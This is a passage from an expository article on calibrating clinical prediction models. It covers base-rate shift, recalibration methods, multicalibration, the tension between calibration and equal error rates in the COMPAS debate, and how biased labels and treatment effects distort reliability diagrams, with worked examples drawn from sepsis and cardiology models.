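Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, builds a method on this correction for cases such as a model trained at a specialist hospital and now used by a family doctor. The method needs no new labels because it estimates the base rate from the model's own confident classifications.

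Unlabelled cases can be enough to estimate a new base rate. In the running example, group C contains 60% of all positives and 4.4% of all negatives. If it makes up 5.6% of the new population, the base rate there must be 2%, as long as the distribution of features among positives and among negatives has not changed.

The base rate can also fall because the new clinic sees fewer high-risk people, while the risk within each group stays the same. The table compares the two situations.

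| Group | Model 1 | Share of cases, rarer condition | True risk, rarer condition | Share of cases, healthier mix | True risk, healthier mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 75.0% | 0.4% | 86% | 2% |
| B | 13% | 19.5% | 2.7% | 11% | 13% |
| C | 60% | 5.6% | 21.6% | 3% | 60% |
| All | | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 5.0% |

With the healthier mix, Model 1 is still perfectly calibrated, and the odds formula would damage it by cutting group C's prediction to 41%. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a fall in the base rate whether to correct the model. Here the unlabelled data would give a warning, because group C's 3% share is below the 4.4% it would have if nobody were positive. Often there is no such warning, and the analyst needs new labelled cases to decide.

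### When the meaning of the features changes

The formula would have worsened the predictions of the model for obstructed coronary arteries that overestimated risk in Innsbruck. Van Calster and colleagues report that 31% of patients in the development data had the disease, against 44% in Innsbruck, so the formula would have multiplied the predicted odds by 1.75. Those odds were already nearly three times too high, and the correction would have left them about five times too high. The Innsbruck patients evidently had features that the model associated with high risk but that were weaker signs of disease there.

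Studies that recruit patients by diagnosis are prone to the same problem. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* describes a sepsis model built on 157 people, 33.8% of whom had sepsis. Among emergency patients with a suspected infection, 5% to 15% have sepsis. By the odds formula, a prediction of 50% would mean a risk of 9% to 26% for these patients. But 38 of the study's 53 sepsis patients were in septic shock, the most severe form, and their average score was 0.62, against 0.40 for the other 15. An emergency department with a larger share of milder cases would see lower scores among its sepsis patients, so the likelihood ratio would change along with the base rate. The paper calls for complete recalibration in the target population before anyone uses the model.

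Such changes can also happen within one hospital. Van Calster and colleagues note that models predicting the success of in vitro fertilisation may shift in calibration as European clinics transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more of them. The change can also be sudden. The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first covid-19 admission, because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* lists the new mix of patients as a possible cause. It adds that correct alerts can also overwhelm a ward, and more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

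### Updating a model or retraining it

A hospital with a drifting model can adjust the intercept, fit a Platt curve or re-estimate the whole model. Van Calster and colleagues suggest starting with the intercept and re-estimating everything only when the new sample is relatively large, because each fitted parameter adds noise. With 500 new cases, this noise raises the expected log loss by about 0.001 for an adjusted intercept, 0.002 for Platt scaling and 0.02 for a refitted regression with 20 inputs. Refitting is worthwhile if the ranking has deteriorated so much that the improvement outweighs the added loss. In Innsbruck, where 4,888 patients were available, re-estimating the coefficients improved the calibration.

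The Epic studies offer indirect evidence on how much local retraining adds. All four health systems in the 2026 comparison had tuned the new version on their own patients, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it would have performed without tuning. The Boston hospitals used it without tuning and got an AUROC of 0.86 per stay, within the range of the tuned versions. Most of the gain over the old version may therefore have come from the new design, although the patients and the exact methods differed.

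Monitoring only how well a model ranks patients can miss drift in its calibration. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, followed a locally trained copy of the new version through 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. They calculated the AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve each week and saw no drift in nearly six months. Both measure ranking, so a weekly calibration intercept would be a more direct check of calibration. With about 240 sepsis cases a week, these hospitals could have estimated the intercept to within about 0.15.

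*KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, includes continuous monitoring of this kind. Its CUSUM alarm goes off when small deviations in one direction add up, and this triggers a new audit. Monitoring is much harder when outcomes take years to appear, because a hospital that predicts ten-year risks has to wait ten years to learn about this year's errors.

### Errors that cancel between subgroups

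Errors can cancel between two clinics as they did between the smokers and non-smokers in group B. Suppose group B's 200 cases come from two clinics of 100, with 22 positives in the north clinic and 4 in the south. Model 1's prediction of 13% still lies on the diagonal of the reliability diagram, and Platt scaling on the pooled data returns a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves the prediction at 13%. The north clinic's patients therefore still miss an intervention at a 20% threshold.

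The obvious remedy is to recalibrate each clinic separately. *KAISEN* fits one Platt curve per group, which preserves the ranking within each group but can change how patients from different groups rank against each other. In the example, using the correct risks for both clinics would raise the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.873 and lower the Brier score from 0.060 to 0.059. The gain comes from adding information about which clinic the patient attends.

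Separate maps need enough cases in every group. The south clinic's 4 positives in 100 are compatible with a true risk of about 2% to 10%. Patients also belong to many groups at once, by age, sex, clinic and illness, and no hospital could fit a separate map to every combination.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a stricter standard that deals with overlapping groups. It requires a model to be calibrated in each of a large collection of groups at the same time. Let h be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let g be 1 for predictions within some interval and 0 otherwise. A model with predictions f is multicalibrated, up to a tolerance α, if

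|E[h × g × (Y − f)]| ≤ α

for every group and every interval. (Some versions scale the tolerance to the group.) For the north clinic and an interval around 13%, 100 of the 1,000 cases have an average error of 0.09, so the expression equals 0.009. For the south clinic, the same error has the opposite sign. Ordinary calibration uses only one group, which contains everybody, so the two errors cancel.

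Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 with an algorithm that looks for a group and an interval of predictions where the error exceeds the tolerance, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that each correction can only lower the squared error. Here, moving the north clinic's predictions to 22% lowers the Brier score by 0.0008, and moving the south clinic's to 4% lowers it by the same amount. This guarantee holds when the corrections are based on the true frequencies. With a finite sample, the algorithm can also adjust predictions to fit differences that arose by chance.

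In practice, plain recalibration often does nearly as well as multicalibration. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) compared Platt scaling, temperature scaling and a 2018-style multicalibration algorithm on a classifier of celebrity photographs and one of online comments. Platt scaling was strong, especially on expected calibration error, and the multicalibration algorithm was competitive on multicalibration error. On four tabular datasets, post-processing did not always reduce multicalibration error even with full labels, partly because many models had little of it already. The study mostly concerns training with incomplete labels, but Futami and Ishida note that its result agrees with a 2024 study by Hansen and colleagues that used ordinary labels. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), Hansen and colleagues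 found that on some benchmarks, models with ordinary calibration, such as isotonic regression, were better multicalibrated than models whose developers had held out data for a separate multicalibration step.

Platt scaling can compete with multicalibration algorithms because most of a badly calibrated model's error may be common to all groups. Model 2 predicts 57.4% for group B, which is 35 percentage points too high for the north clinic and 53 too high for the south. After Platt scaling, both clinics are off by 9 points. A multicalibration algorithm could then remove only those 9 points, and it would need data to estimate them.

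With a great deal of data, other methods can outperform Platt scaling. *MCGrad*, by Tax, Haimovich and colleagues at Meta (2025), describes a method the company uses. It trains boosted trees on the cases' features and the model's predictions, so developers need to name only the relevant features, not every group. It repeats this until the log loss on held-out cases stops falling. In live tests on 27 of Meta's models, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. These results are consistent with the benchmarks, because Meta has far more labelled cases than a typical study. The method also uses features that Platt scaling ignores, so it can improve the ranking as well as the calibration.

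### Calibration and equal error rates

A model can be calibrated within every group and still have very different error rates across groups. This became a public dispute in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with about 24% of white defendants. The tool's makers replied that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

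Two theoretical results explain how both statements could be true. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for positives in each group, and the same average score for negatives. They proved that a model can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) reached a similar conclusion from an identity that holds at any threshold. With base rate π and PPV for the share of flagged cases that are positive,

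false-positive rate = π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity.

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false-positive rate and the same sensitivity.

For example, Model 1 is perfectly calibrated in both the original population and the healthier one from the table above, and a 20% threshold selects group C in each.

| | Original population | Healthier population |
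|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 5% |
| Share of flagged cases that are positive | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 36% |
| Average prediction for positives | 40% | 26% |
| Average prediction for negatives | 6.7% | 3.8% |

People without the condition are more than three times as likely to get a needless intervention in the original population as in the healthier one, while people with the condition are more likely to miss a useful intervention in the healthier population.

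Several replies defend calibration as the more important condition. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel (2018) argue that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so a difference between groups does not prove unfair treatment. Equalising the rates would normally require a different threshold for each group, so a decision-maker would act on some people in one group but not on equally risky people in the other. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues that, of the main statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness, because a perfectly fair model can violate the others.

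Another reply is that the conflict between calibration and equal error rates can be reduced. Geoff Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed that a model can be calibrated and still have one error rate equal across groups. This requires withholding the real predictions for some members of one group and giving them the group's average instead. *KAISEN* keeps its calibrated probabilities and chooses a separate threshold for each group to narrow the gap in error rates, provided accuracy stays at or above 96% of its earlier level. Under the cost formula, a lower threshold for one group means treating a missed case in that group as more serious, which requires justification.

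Calibration alone is a weak safeguard, as Corbett-Davies and Goel also point out. In the earlier example, a developer who left out the clinic, by accident or design, would deny the north clinic's patients an intervention and still have a perfect reliability diagram. The defence of calibration also depends on the recorded base rates being accurate.

### Labels that record something else

Suppose 20% of people in each of two districts reoffend, and police arrest half of the reoffenders in one district and a quarter in the other. Court records show reoffending rates of 10% and 5%. A model trained on these records can predict 10% and 5%, and its reliability diagram will be perfect, because the diagram's vertical axis plots the rates from the same records. The model rates people in the heavily policed district as twice as risky as people in the other, and it understates the true risk in both.

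Health-care costs can be a misleading measure of medical need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted future costs, and Black and white patients with the same score did have similar costs. But the Black patients were considerably sicker, because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Checking the algorithm's predictions against costs would not have revealed this problem, and recalibrating them to costs would have preserved it.

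*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests for faults of this kind by checking whether a score predicts its intended outcome better than something it should not be predicting, such as race. It fits a separate Platt curve for each outcome to put the comparison on one scale. COMPAS failed the test with and without Platt scaling. When the unwanted outcome was race, a model of law students passed without scaling but failed with it. Recalibration can therefore help expose a faulty target but cannot correct it.

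A common difficulty in medicine is that an outcome can have several reasonable definitions. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of Epic sepsis scores with three official definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Positive visits | AUROC | ECE | Positives among 135,163 emergency visits without admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 | 374 |
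| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 | 44 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 6 |

Epic's raw scores are poor probabilities under every definition of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3 their ECE is 0.05, worse than the 0.029 from predicting zero for everyone. Epic's score is not meant as a probability, and Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Platt scaling could correct the average predicted risk, but only for one definition at a time. Scores calibrated to Sepsis-3 would predict about 2.5 times as many cases as meet the SEP-1 definition. The definitions differ most for people sent home from the emergency department, who rarely count as positive under the Adult Sepsis Event definition.

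The Sepsis-3 label that hospitals compute also depends on what clinicians do. Wong and colleagues explain that a patient counts as positive only if staff have ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a patient with unnoticed sepsis counts as negative. Suppose group B had 40 true cases and doctors recognised only the 26 that were recorded. The true risk is 20%, high enough to act on at a 20% threshold, but the recorded rate is 13%. Model 1 also predicts 13%, so the reliability diagram shows perfect calibration even though the predictions are below the true risk.

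### Treatment that prevents the event

Acting on an accurate prediction can also make it look wrong. Suppose a hospital treats all 100 patients in group C because Model 1 gives them a 60% risk, and the treatment prevents 80% of the events. Only 12 patients then have the event. On a reliability diagram, Model 1 now seems to overestimate group C's risk fivefold, although 60% was the correct risk without treatment.

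Recalibrating on these outcomes makes matters worse, because it estimates the risk under current care, while the decision to treat depends on the risk without treatment. Group B has 26 events among 200 cases and group C has 12 among 100, so isotonic regression pools them at 38 / 300, or 12.7%. The new model has a perfect reliability diagram on the treated patients. But no group's predicted risk is above the 20% threshold any more, so the hospital stops treating group C, and the 60 events return.

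Alerts can also distort the labels in the other direction. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Both Wong and colleagues and *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* warn of this. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the old version had already been sending alerts at all four health systems, so it may have affected the earlier rates.

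The cleanest remedy is to collect labels while the model runs with its scores hidden from staff. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both did this. It removes the model's own influence, but not that of doctors who treat high-risk patients on their own judgement. Silent testing is easiest before a hospital starts to use a model. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both Epic versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.
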